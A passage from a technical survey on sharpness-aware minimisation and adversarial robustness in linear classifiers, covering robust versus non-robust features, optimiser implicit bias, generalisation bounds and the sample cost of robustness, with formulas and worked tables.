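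A test with random initial weights is less convincing. At its stated settings (weights of typical size 0.65 and ρ = 0.1), the formula again predicts that the largest coordinate grows fastest from the start. The smaller coordinates may have led early only because they started with larger weights, which could also happen under gradient descent.

Moon and colleagues also tried networks whose layers are full matrices or convolutions. For a two-layer linear network, they split a random 5 × 5 input matrix into five components of different strengths and trained for 5,000 epochs from a range of starting scales. Below a scale of 0.225, SAM failed to reach a low loss. Above it, the component the trained network relied on most shifted from the weakest to the strongest as the scale increased.

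A linear convolutional network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation showed the same shift on an artificial image made from five frequency bands. When trained with gradient descent, the network relied on the same band at every starting scale. The low frequencies in this image were always the weak ones, so the test does not distinguish a preference for weak features from a preference for low frequencies.

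The experiments on real images used small nonlinear convolutional networks and Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that influence a prediction. On 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 3, networks trained with gradient descent relied mainly on the white strokes, while those trained with SAM relied more on the black background. On photographs of house numbers, SAM emphasised whichever was darker, the digits or the background.

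The house-number result suggests that brightness matters more than whether a region belongs to the digit. But dark pixels probably do not correspond to the small coordinates of the theory, because MNIST's background pixels are exactly zero, and in a diagonal network the weight on a coordinate that is always zero never changes. The MNIST runs also used ρ = 0.5, ten times the default Foret and colleagues recommended.

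Sequential amplification probably does not account for most of SAM's usual gain in accuracy either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and measured a test error of 4.75% for ordinary training, 3.94% for SAM and 4.15% for SAM without normalisation. Removing normalisation, the step that drives the amplification, therefore left most of the gain intact. The amplification of small coordinates also happens mainly early in training, whereas Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late In Training* that using SAM for only the last few epochs generalises nearly as well as using it throughout.

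### Losses with a finite minimum

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had analysed SAM on diagonal networks four years earlier and found a lasting effect on the solution. They studied regression, where the squared error can reach zero at finite weights. The true β has only a few nonzero coordinates, but many choices of β fit the data perfectly because there are more coordinates than examples.

The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on the initial weights. Small initial weights lead towards the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and large ones lead towards the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 solution suits this problem because it tends to have few nonzero coordinates. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that SAM with a small enough ρ reaches the solution that gradient descent would have reached from smaller initial weights. This effective reduction in the initial weights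 is larger when the loss falls more slowly, because it depends on the loss accumulated during training.

In regression, full-batch SAM on a single example μ shrinks the effective initial weight on coordinate j by a factor exp(−cρμⱼ²J), where c is a constant and J is the integral of the squared prediction error. This closely resembles the factor exp(−2ρμⱼ²I) under the logistic loss, and both shrink the weights most where |μⱼ| is largest. The factor permanently affects which solution training reaches in regression, because the weights stop at finite values, but in separable classification the weights keep growing until it no longer affects their direction.

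The regression analysis also favours 1-SAM over full-batch SAM. For random inputs with far more coordinates than examples, an informal calculation suggests that 1-SAM's effect is about n times as strong, where n is the number of examples. In the experiments, 1-SAM clearly improved test loss, while full-batch SAM helped only marginally even at its best ρ.

Their analysis leaves out normalisation, so the weight change is zero at a perfect fit and SAM can stay there. For the same reason, SAM has little effect near a minimum. When they switched from gradient descent to 1-SAM after 10,000 steps, they needed ρ = 10 to see a clear improvement, compared with 0.175 when they used 1-SAM from the start.

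Normalised SAM can fail to reach a finite minimum. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, give a one-dimensional example in which the loss is a sine wave with period 1.2ρ. From a point 0.2ρ to the right of a minimum, the uphill step of length ρ lands on the next minimum. The gradient there is zero, so SAM stays 0.2ρ from the first minimum.

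SAM can also collapse to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. In *An SDE for Modeling SAM*, Compagnoni, Orvieto and colleagues (2023) started several optimisers near a saddle, along a direction that leads away from it. Full-batch SAM returned to the saddle, while the other methods escaped. In a two-layer diagonal network, the point where all weights are zero is a saddle of this kind, so small initial weights can leave SAM stuck at a loss of ln 2 on data that gradient descent would separate.

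## Robust and non-robust features in a linear model

On separable data, SAM doesn't change the final direction of a plain linear classifier. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used a linear classifier to explain why SAM makes networks more robust to changed inputs. Their explanation relies on a data model in which a classifier can use one feature that an adversary can't reverse and many that the adversary can.

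### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model to explain why adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other n coordinates is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

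When p = 0.95, n = 100 and η = 0.2, the strong feature x₁ alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature does so only 58% of the time. But the sum of the weak features has mean 20y and standard deviation 10, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

The most accurate classifier combines both kinds. The log-odds of the label being +1 are

ln(p/(1 − p)) x₁ + 2η(x₂ + … + xₙ₊₁),

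so the best classifier is linear. If every weak feature has weight 1, the strong one should have weight ln(19)/0.4 ≈ 7.36, which gives 99.2% accuracy.

An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.4 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.2y to −0.2y. The weak features then indicate the wrong label as reliably as they used to indicate the right one. The same attack can only reduce the magnitude of the strong feature, x₁, from 1 to 0.6, so its sign doesn't change. Tsipras and colleagues therefore call x₁ a robust feature and the others non-robust.

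| Weight on x₁ (weak weights are 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 7.36 | 99.2% | 93.3% | 5.7% |
| 14.7 | 98.5% | 95.4% | 12.5% |
| x₁ alone, no weak features | 95% | 95% | 95% |

### Why no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict affects every classifier, linear or not, even with unlimited data. If ε is at least 2η, a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

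In the proof, the adversary shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label. Suppose the true label is +1 and x₁ is also +1. After the attack, the input looks just like an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier that usually gets those unaltered inputs right must usually get the attacked ones wrong. Inputs with a misleading strong feature make up only 5% of the data, but a classifier must get most of them right for its clean accuracy to be well above 95%.

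They also prove that the training method determines which features a linear classifier uses. With η at least 4/√n and p at most 0.975, a support vector machine with weights of length 1 has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Adversarial training makes the same classifier use only x₁, so its clean and robust accuracy are both p. Their proof assumes ε ≥ 2η here too, but ε ≥ η is enough, because the attack then leaves no useful signal in the weak features.

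A linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s behaved similarly. With ε = 0.2, adversarial training raised its robust test accuracy from 15% to 75% and lowered its clean training accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1%. (The printed clean test accuracy after adversarial training, 70%, must be wrong, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.) The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by ε. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier. So at least on this task, much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from discarding weakly correlated features.

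### How much weight each method gives the strong feature

Zhang and colleagues measure reliance on the robust feature by

W = w₁ / (w₂ + … + wₙ₊₁).

They show that for ε below η, robust accuracy rises with W until W reaches the value that adversarial training produces. Ordinary training gives

W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη),

which follows directly from the log-odds. In the example, W is 7.36/100, or about 0.074.

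Adversarial training effectively replaces η with η − ε, because the attack reduces the mean of every weak feature by ε. This multiplies W by η/(η − ε). With ε = 0.1, W doubles to 0.147.

The derivation omits the attack on x₁ because it cannot change the sign of x₁. But the classifier adds the features together, so reducing x₁ from 1 to 0.9 still lowers the score. Including this effect raises W from 0.147 to 0.164 at ε = 0.1. The difference soon grows. At ε = 0.12 the formula gives W = 0.184, but among classifiers that weight the weak features equally, the best one gives them zero weight.

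For SAM, they fix every weak weight at 1 and let w₁ change by up to ρ in either direction. The best w₁ is the one for which accuracy is the same at both ends of this range. Accuracy falls more slowly when w₁ is too large than when it is too small, so the best w₁ under SAM is slightly higher than under ordinary training. For small ρ, their theorem says that SAM multiplies W by about

1 + 2ρ²/3.

With ρ = 0.1, this is a rise of 0.67%. It would increase robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 by about 0.03 percentage points, a tiny fraction of the gain that Zhang and colleagues measured in deep networks. Matching the doubling from adversarial training would require 2ρ²/3 = 1, or a ρ of about 1.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM's perturbation is more moderate than that of adversarial training and needs a much larger limit to achieve the same robustness. However, they derived the formula for small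 ρ, and 1.2 is outside that range.

### An error in the formula for SAM

The formula also overstates SAM's effect because of a mistake in the proof. The rate at which accuracy changes with w₁ contains the factor e^(−w₁²/2n), from the normal distribution of the summed weak features. The proof replaces it with e^(−w₁²), which makes accuracy appear much more lopsided around its peak than it is. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the same work, contains the same mistake.

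With the right factor, SAM multiplies W by about

1 + ρ²/(3n).

In the example, W now rises by 0.003% instead of 0.67%. Without the small-ρ approximation, doubling W requires a ρ of about 18. This is larger than the resulting weight on x₁, 14.7, so the perturbation could reverse that weight's sign. Under the proof's assumptions, SAM still increases W, but the effect is negligible at any ordinary ρ.

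### What ρ means when only the direction counts

Those assumptions matter more than the slip. The loss in these theorems is the expected classification error, which depends only on the direction of w. Doubling every weight leaves every prediction the same but halves the size of a change of length ρ relative to w. The value of ρ is therefore meaningful only once the scale of w is fixed.

Wei and colleagues fix the scale of the weights in their main text by setting every weak weight to 1 "without loss of generality". In the 2024 version, this step appears only in the appendix. It is harmless for ordinary and adversarial training, where only the ratio of the weights matters. It does lose generality for SAM, because the same ρ would have one-hundredth of the effect on W if the weak weights were 10 instead of 1.

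This problem is familiar in practice. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that SAM's sharpness measure changes when the weights are rescaled, because the radius stays fixed, and describes a remedy that allows larger changes to larger weights.

The choice of scale can even reverse the theorem's conclusion. Suppose w has length 1 and SAM may change all the weights, not just w₁. SAM's effect then depends on the angle through which it can turn w. Turning the most accurate classifier by 0.2 radians towards the strong feature lowers accuracy by 0.21 percentage points, while turning it by the same angle towards the weak features lowers accuracy by 0.15 points. SAM therefore moves slightly towards the weak features, and W falls. The proof gets the opposite result because adding a fixed amount to w₁ turns the classifier less when w₁ is already large.

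Another unstated choice is whether the examples share one weight change. The theorem's objective uses the worst change for each example separately, as 1-SAM does, but the proof uses one change for the whole distribution, as full-batch SAM does. If 1-SAM may change only w₁, the worst change lowers every score by exactly ρ, because x₁ is always 1 or −1. An attack of size ρ/n on each weak feature would have the same effect, so 1-SAM multiplies W by η/(η − ρ/n).

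| Version of SAM | Change in W at ρ = 0.1 | ρ that doubles W |
|---|---|---|
| One shared change to w₁, printed formula | +0.67% | 1.2 |
| One shared change to w₁, corrected | +0.003% | 18 |
| Separate change to w₁ for each example | +0.5% | 10 |
| One shared change to all weights, w of length 1 | just under −1% | none: W falls for small ρ |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others in size, because w has a length of about 12 when the weak weights are 1, but its sign counts against the theorem. Even the row most favourable to SAM is far from the 100% rise under adversarial training with ε = 0.1.

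### Classification error and logistic loss

Classifiers are not trained by gradient descent on classification error, because the error on a single example is 0 or 1 and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. SAM's uphill step would therefore have no direction. The theorems use the error averaged over the whole distribution, which is a smooth function of w.

The formulas for ordinary and adversarial training also hold for the expected logistic loss, if the attack again does not change x₁. Logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the log-odds, which are linear in this model. The minimiser has a weight of 2.94 on the strong feature and 0.4 on each weak one, so W is again 0.074. Adversarial training reduces each weak weight to 0.2 and doubles W.

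The SAM formula does not carry over in this way. It depends on how quickly the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and the logistic loss rises differently from classification error. However, the logistic loss has a minimiser of definite length here, so ρ would have a clear meaning without normalisation.

The proofs also use a lemma from Tsipras and colleagues to justify equal weights on the weak features, although that lemma concerns a support vector machine with an ℓ2 penalty. For ordinary training, the log-odds also imply that these weights are equal, but for SAM this remains an assumption.

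### Why this does not contradict the max-margin result

Zhang and colleagues proved that SAM changes the direction of w, whereas Moon and colleagues proved, for a different problem, that the limiting direction stays the same.

The classes overlap in the feature model, so even the best classifier gets 0.8% of inputs wrong. Zhang and colleagues ask which w minimises the expected error on such data. Moon and colleagues instead study logistic training on a fixed, separable training set as the number of steps goes to infinity. In this limit, the weights grow so large that ρ becomes negligible.

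The same feature model can produce both separable and non-separable training sets. A training set of 100 examples with 101 coordinates each is almost surely separable, so in the limit SAM and gradient descent give the strong feature the same relative weight. With 10,000 examples, even the best classifier would misclassify about 80, so the training set is almost certainly not separable. The logistic loss then has a finite minimum, and SAM can permanently change W.

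The normalisation, which fixes the weak weights at 1, explains the rest of the apparent conflict. Without it, SAM could lengthen w in the direction that minimises the ordinary error until a change of size ρ had almost no effect on the error. No other direction could do better, because SAM's worst-case error is never lower than the ordinary error. In the theorem, SAM changes W only because the normalisation prevents it from lengthening w in this way.

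### From one linear layer to a deep network

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that W does not directly generalise to networks with several layers, but they believe the underlying insight does. Their informal argument applies the symmetry between inputs and weights in a dot product to one linear layer inside a network. They suggest that if later layers still work well when that layer's weights change, they may also work well when its input changes. This is a reason to look for robustness in networks trained with SAM, but it doesn't show that those networks rely on more robust features.

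*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. The researchers compared each network with four others that had the same design and training method but different random starting weights. If an adversarial change to an image also alters the combined output of the other four, they treat it as manipulating a predictive feature of the data. If it fools only the network under attack, they attribute it to a flaw in that network, which they call an adversarial bug.

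They then measured the average size of the smallest change that manipulates such features.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | House numbers, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.38 | 0.021 |
| SAM | 0.013 | 0.38 | 0.019 |
| Adversarial | 0.051 | 1.61 | 0.045 |

If SAM made networks rely on more robust features, these changes would have to be larger than under ordinary training. With SAM, they were the same size on CIFAR-10 and slightly smaller on the house numbers. Adversarial training made them two to four times as large.

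SAM reduced the share of adversarial bugs. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 3/255, 14.3% of successful attacks on the ordinary network left the other networks' output almost unchanged, compared with 0.5% for SAM. Crawford and colleagues therefore attribute SAM's robustness against small attacks to the removal of blind spots. They caution that bugs and feature-based attacks probably lie on a continuum, and their method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn much the same features. Even so, the near-identical feature measurements are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, and the linear model has no counterpart to blind spots that vary between networks.

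## How well robust linear classifiers generalise

A large margin protects the training examples, but a new example may lie closer to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a deep network on CIFAR-10. It labelled about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but it withstood attacks on only 47% of test images, compared with nearly all of its training images. For linear classifiers, much is known in theory about the size of this gap, which depends on the norm of w as well as on the amount of data.

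### What the attack adds to a generalisation bound

One standard bound on the gap uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. To compute it, we give each training input a random sign, find the classifier in the set whose scores best match the signs, and average the match over many draws of the signs. A set that fits random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the training data, so the training error of a classifier chosen from it is a poor guide to its error on new data.

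An attack subtracts ε‖w‖∗ from every signed score. When the signs are random, these subtractions largely cancel, and their average has a typical size of ε‖w‖∗/√n for n examples. It improves the match only about half the time. The attack therefore adds at most

ε/(2√n) × the largest dual norm of any w in the set

to the complexity.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ℓ1. Among weight vectors with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the largest ℓ1 norm is W, whatever the dimension d. Among those with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, it is √d W, or 100W when d is 10,000. For ℓp attacks and a limit on the ℓr norm, the extra factor is d^(1/p∗ − 1/r), where p∗ is the dual of p. This factor grows with dimension only when r is larger than p∗.

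Earlier researchers concluded that training should keep the dual norm of w small. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) point out that W also depends on the choice of norm, because the set must be large enough to contain a good classifier. They assume that some true weight vector labels all the data robustly, and compare ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits under ℓ∞ attacks. A vector is dense if most of its d entries are of ordinary size, and sparse if only k of them are nonzero. The table gives the size of each bound up to constants and a common factor of 1/√n.

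| True weights | Inputs | Bound under an ℓ1 limit | Bound under an ℓ2 limit | Which norm does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd | ℓ2 slightly at ε = 0, similar for larger ε |
| sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | ℓ1 |
| dense | sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd | ℓ2 |
| sparse | sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) | similar at ε = 0, ℓ1 for larger ε |

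In the last row, the attack creates a difference between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits that is absent in ordinary training. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, the attack contributes ten times as much to the bound under the ℓ2 limit as under the ℓ1 limit. But the logarithm makes the clean part of the ℓ1 bound about 4.5 times as large as that of the ℓ2 bound, so the ℓ1 bound is smaller only when ε is a substantial fraction of a typical nonzero input coordinate.

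These bounds are too loose to predict error rates. With dense weights and inputs, they are uninformative until n is of the order of d². They are useful as a guide to which norm to keep small.

### Matching the optimiser to the attack

An optimiser can keep a norm small without an explicit penalty. Steepest descent generalises gradient descent by measuring the length of each step in a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

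Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that on separable data, with the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent maximises the lowest signed score divided by the chosen norm of w. Equivalently, w tends to the direction of the smallest vector, in that norm, that gives every example a signed score of at least 1.

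The main idea of the proof is easiest to see with infinitely small steps. Let γ be the largest value that the lowest score can take when w has norm 1, L the total loss and G the dual norm of its gradient. Gunasekar and colleagues show that G is at least γL. The logarithm of the loss falls at the rate G²/L, which is at least γG, while the norm of w grows at a rate of at most G. So −ln L grows at least γ times as fast as the norm of w. The lowest score is never below −ln L, so its ratio to the norm must approach γ.

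The lowest score divided by ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ∞ margin, so coordinate descent maximises that margin, even though it trains only on unaltered inputs. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues drew this conclusion for steepest descent in general in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021). Sign descent gives the most robust classifier against ℓ1 attacks, gradient descent against ℓ2 attacks, and coordinate descent against ℓ∞ attacks.

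The two points used earlier, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, illustrate the result.

| Ordinary training with | Limiting direction | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 0.750 | 0.530 | 0.375 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0.625 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Starting from zero, coordinate descent changes only the first weight, so its classifier has the largest possible ℓ∞ margin after one step. Gradient descent needed adversarial training with ε = 1/4 to reach the same classifier.

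Faghri and colleagues stress that this robustness requires no extra computation or choice of ε. It does require separable data and a loss with an exponential tail. For the squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues found that the solution can depend on the step size, and that even infinitely small steps need not lead to the smallest solution. AdaGrad rescales each weight's step by its past gradients. Even with the exponential loss, its accumulated squared gradients stay finite, so the starting point and step size can permanently affect the direction of w.

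The guarantee also covers only the training examples. It ensures the largest possible margin around them, but whether that margin helps on new data depends on properties like the sparsity in the first table.

### Adversarial training with different optimisers

Tsilivis and colleagues extended Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem to adversarial training, again with infinitely small steps. If ε is below the largest margin in the attack's norm, steepest descent tends to the smallest w, in the optimiser's norm, that gives every attacked example a score of at least 1. This generalises Li and colleagues' result for gradient descent, including its equivalent form, which adds a multiple of the attack's dual norm to the optimiser's norm. The multiple grows with ε, so the solution depends more on the attack and less on the optimiser as ε increases.

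At the largest feasible ε, only a classifier with the largest margin in the attack's norm can withstand every allowed change to the training data, so all the optimisers must approach the same classifier. For the two points above, the largest feasible ε is 0.5, the largest ℓ∞ margin, but all three optimisers already tend to (1, 0) once ε exceeds 0.25.

Below that limit, the choice of optimiser can make a large difference. Tsilivis and colleagues generated data with 512 coordinates and trained with ℓ∞ attacks small enough for a linear classifier to withstand on every training example. With dense weights and inputs, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, coordinate descent's robust generalisation gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller, although the bounds had predicted similar performance.

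When the true weights had only four nonzero entries, coordinate descent did better than gradient descent even without an attack. Averaged over training-set sizes, its advantage grew as the attack strength ε rose from zero to a quarter of the largest feasible value, and disappeared for large enough ε. In some cases with dense true weights and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did not outperform gradient descent, as the third row of the first table suggests.

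Changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues also used gradient descent to train a diagonal network in which the weight on coordinate j is aⱼ² − bⱼ². Adversarial training of this network favours a small total Σ(aⱼ² + bⱼ²). For a given weight, aⱼ² + bⱼ² is smallest when aⱼ or bⱼ is zero, and it then equals the absolute value of the weight. Minimising the total therefore amounts to minimising the ℓ1 norm of the classifier.

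Like coordinate descent, gradient descent on this network outperformed gradient descent on the plain linear classifier in the simulations. The theory guarantees only that the network's direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the ℓ1 problem, not that it is always the global minimum.

### Exact errors in high dimensions

Bounds can miss a 20-point difference because they have to cover the worst case. Other work calculates the error itself, for Gaussian inputs and labels that come from a true weight vector w⋆. The number of examples n and the number of coordinates d both go to infinity while their ratio α = n/d stays fixed. In this limit, random fluctuations average out, and a small system of equations gives the error of the trained classifier. The attack strength ε has to shrink as d grows, or the attack would flip every prediction. For ℓ∞ attacks, ε has to be on the order of 1/√d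 times a coordinate's standard deviation.

These analyses split the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until the adversary changes them. Without label noise, the clean error is the angle between w and w⋆ divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° gives an error of 10%. The boundary error depends on this angle and on the largest change the adversary can make to the score, ε‖w‖∗, divided by the score's standard deviation.

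*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) describes a conflict between clean error and boundary error. If the attack's reach is fixed, turning w towards w⋆ lowers the clean error and raises the boundary error, because more of the inputs near the boundary start out correct. Their sum, the robust error, always falls, because inputs that were already wrong also count as robust errors. Lowering the clean error conflicts with lowering the robust error when turning w towards w⋆ also increases the attack's reach.

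Their model divides the coordinates into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label, and exposure to the attack. The perturbations used in training can have a different shape from those used in testing, so the designer can choose which blocks to defend most strongly.

With only one kind of block, adversarial training makes almost no difference once data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that its effect on both the clean and the robust error shrinks at least as fast as 1/α. In this case the attack penalises w equally in every direction, so with enough data standard and adversarial training both recover the direction of w⋆.

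When two blocks of coordinates are equally useful but differ in robustness, the choice of defence has a lasting effect. Defending the less robust block more strongly during training raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error, so their sum, the total error, can rise or fall. Defending all coordinates equally worked well, because the less robust block has a smaller margin and so reacts more to the same defence. Tanner and colleagues also give a condition under which a small shift in the defence lowers the total error, and state that it always holds for weak enough attacks. It appears instead to fail for such attacks, because the boundary error vanishes as the attack weakens, so reducing it cannot make up for a fixed rise in the clean error.

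The best strength of adversarial training also depends on the direction of the attack. If the attack is mainly perpendicular to w⋆, strong enough adversarial training eliminates the boundary error without reducing clean accuracy, because the classifier doesn't need those directions. If the attack is mainly along w⋆, the classifier can't avoid it without giving up useful information, and an intermediate strength works best.

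Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, used the same approach to study the choice of norm. They added a penalty, λ times the sum of |wⱼ|^r, to the adversarial loss and tuned λ for each r. Under ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ1 regularisation (r = 1) gave a lower robust error than ℓ2 (r = 2) when ε was large and α small. With one example per coordinate, the best r fell smoothly from 2 to 1 as ε increased, so a value between them worked best at intermediate ε.

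The advantage of ℓ1 when data are scarce comes from the boundary error, which vanishes for ℓ1 as α approaches zero but not for the other penalties tested. This happens because ℓ1 solutions are sparse, typically with no more nonzero weights than there are training examples. For Gaussian inputs, the reach of an ℓ∞ attack is ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is at most 10ε for 100 nonzero weights but 100ε for 10,000 equal ones. With so few data, the ℓ1 classifier is barely better than guessing, but the attack does not make it much worse. This may also be why coordinate descent did so well in the dense simulations, where its classifier had no advantage on unaltered inputs.

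### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

If an adversary changes a 3 until it really looks like a 7, a classifier that answers "7" is correct, but the robust errors above would count its answer as a mistake. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, therefore define a consistent attack as a change that flips the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score w⋆·x unchanged. This condition is stricter than keeping the true label the same, so their measure is a lower bound on the damage that label-preserving changes can do.

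In the linear case, a consistent change must be perpendicular to w⋆. It can therefore only exploit the part of w that doesn't point along w⋆. They prove that a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

ε × (the distance from w to the line through w⋆, in the dual norm) ≥ |w·x|.

For an unrestricted attack, the distance is replaced by the full dual norm of w.

Under ℓ2, the distance from w to the line is the length of w times the sine of the angle between w and w⋆. At 18° the sine is 0.31, so a consistent attack can shift the score less than a third as far as an unrestricted attack of the same size. If an unrestricted attack can shift the score by half a standard deviation, the formulas give an error of 10% on clean inputs, 17% under consistent attacks and 39% under unrestricted attacks. More than half of the robust error in this example therefore comes from changes that also alter the true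 score.

More data reduces the angle, so the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary one as α grows. It doesn't reach zero at any finite α, because even the best possible estimate of w⋆ is slightly off when the true weights come from a continuous distribution. Penalising the dual norm of w also helps, since the distance to the line cannot exceed that norm.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro also varied the number of features in a model where the classifier receives only a noisy transformation of the inputs that determine the label. Over a moderate range, adding features lowered the consistent robust error but increased the part of it that came from inputs the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. With an extreme number of features, both trends reversed. Whether larger models are more robust therefore depends on the measure and the range of sizes.

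### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues constructed a problem in which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy, but robustness needs many more. Each input x is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ has length √d and the noise has standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4) in each coordinate. The simplest classifier averages yx over the training examples.

Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. With a single training example, w is mostly noise, but the signed score of a new input has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550. Clean accuracy is over 99.9% because the noise in w and the noise in the new input are independent and mostly cancel. An ℓ∞ adversary knows w and can shift every coordinate of the input against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.25, this lowers the score by about 10,200, and robust accuracy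 falls to about one half.

Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight of w by √n. With four examples, the attack lowers the score by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy is again over 99.9%. In general, the attack becomes harmless when εσ/√n is small enough, which requires n to be of the order of ε²√d.

No other method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm, including those that produce nonlinear classifiers, has an average robust error close to one half when θ is random. Robust accuracy requires more examples than standard accuracy unless ε is below about d^(−1/4), in which case a single example is enough for both.

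The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the distribution of the data. In a second model, each coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a deep network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robust accuracy.

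Where more examples are necessary, they may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into two parts, one measuring accuracy and the other measuring whether predictions stay the same under attack. The second part doesn't involve the true labels, so training can reduce it on unlabelled inputs. They show that with enough unlabelled inputs, robust learning can need almost as few labelled examples as ordinary learning, and they report improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

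### When clean accuracy recovers

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In one experiment in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), it raised a deep network's robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The network had 100% clean and robust accuracy on its training set, so it was flexible enough to fit both clean and adversarial inputs.

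One explanation, from the feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, is that the two goals conflict even with unlimited data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* demonstrates another with a convex problem where a single predictor is best on both measures, but adversarial training still has lower clean accuracy when examples are few. Convexity rules out a failure of the optimiser, so the drop in accuracy must come from the small sample, and in problems of this kind it disappears with enough data. The same happens in Tanner and colleagues' single-block model, where the difference in clean error shrinks at least as fast as 1/α.

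The recovery need not be steady. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that, under ℓ∞ attacks on Gaussian data and on data with two-valued coordinates, additional examples can at first widen the gap in clean error between adversarially and ordinarily trained classifiers. They also determined whether and when the gap starts to shrink. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that more data can raise or lower a robust model's clean accuracy, or make its clean error fall, rise and fall again. A gap that grows when a data set doubles in size may therefore still shrink with more data.

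### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, when data are scarce, adversarial training can reduce accuracy under the attack it trains on. This result contradicts the usual view that adversarial training at least improves that accuracy, whereas the drawbacks described so far are compatible with it.

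In Clarysse and colleagues' model, the first coordinate is exactly r/2 for label +1 and −r/2 for label −1. The other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by at most ε < r/2, so the sign of that coordinate always gives the right label. They call this a directed attack because it targets the true signal. It preserves the label but not the true score, so it would not count as consistent in the stricter sense above.

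With fewer examples than noise coordinates, a linear classifier can separate the training set using the noise alone. Let g be the largest ℓ2 margin it can achieve that way. During training, the attack reduces the signal in every example from r/2 to r/2 − ε, so the robust max-margin classifier weights the signal and the noise in the ratio

(r/2 − ε) : g.

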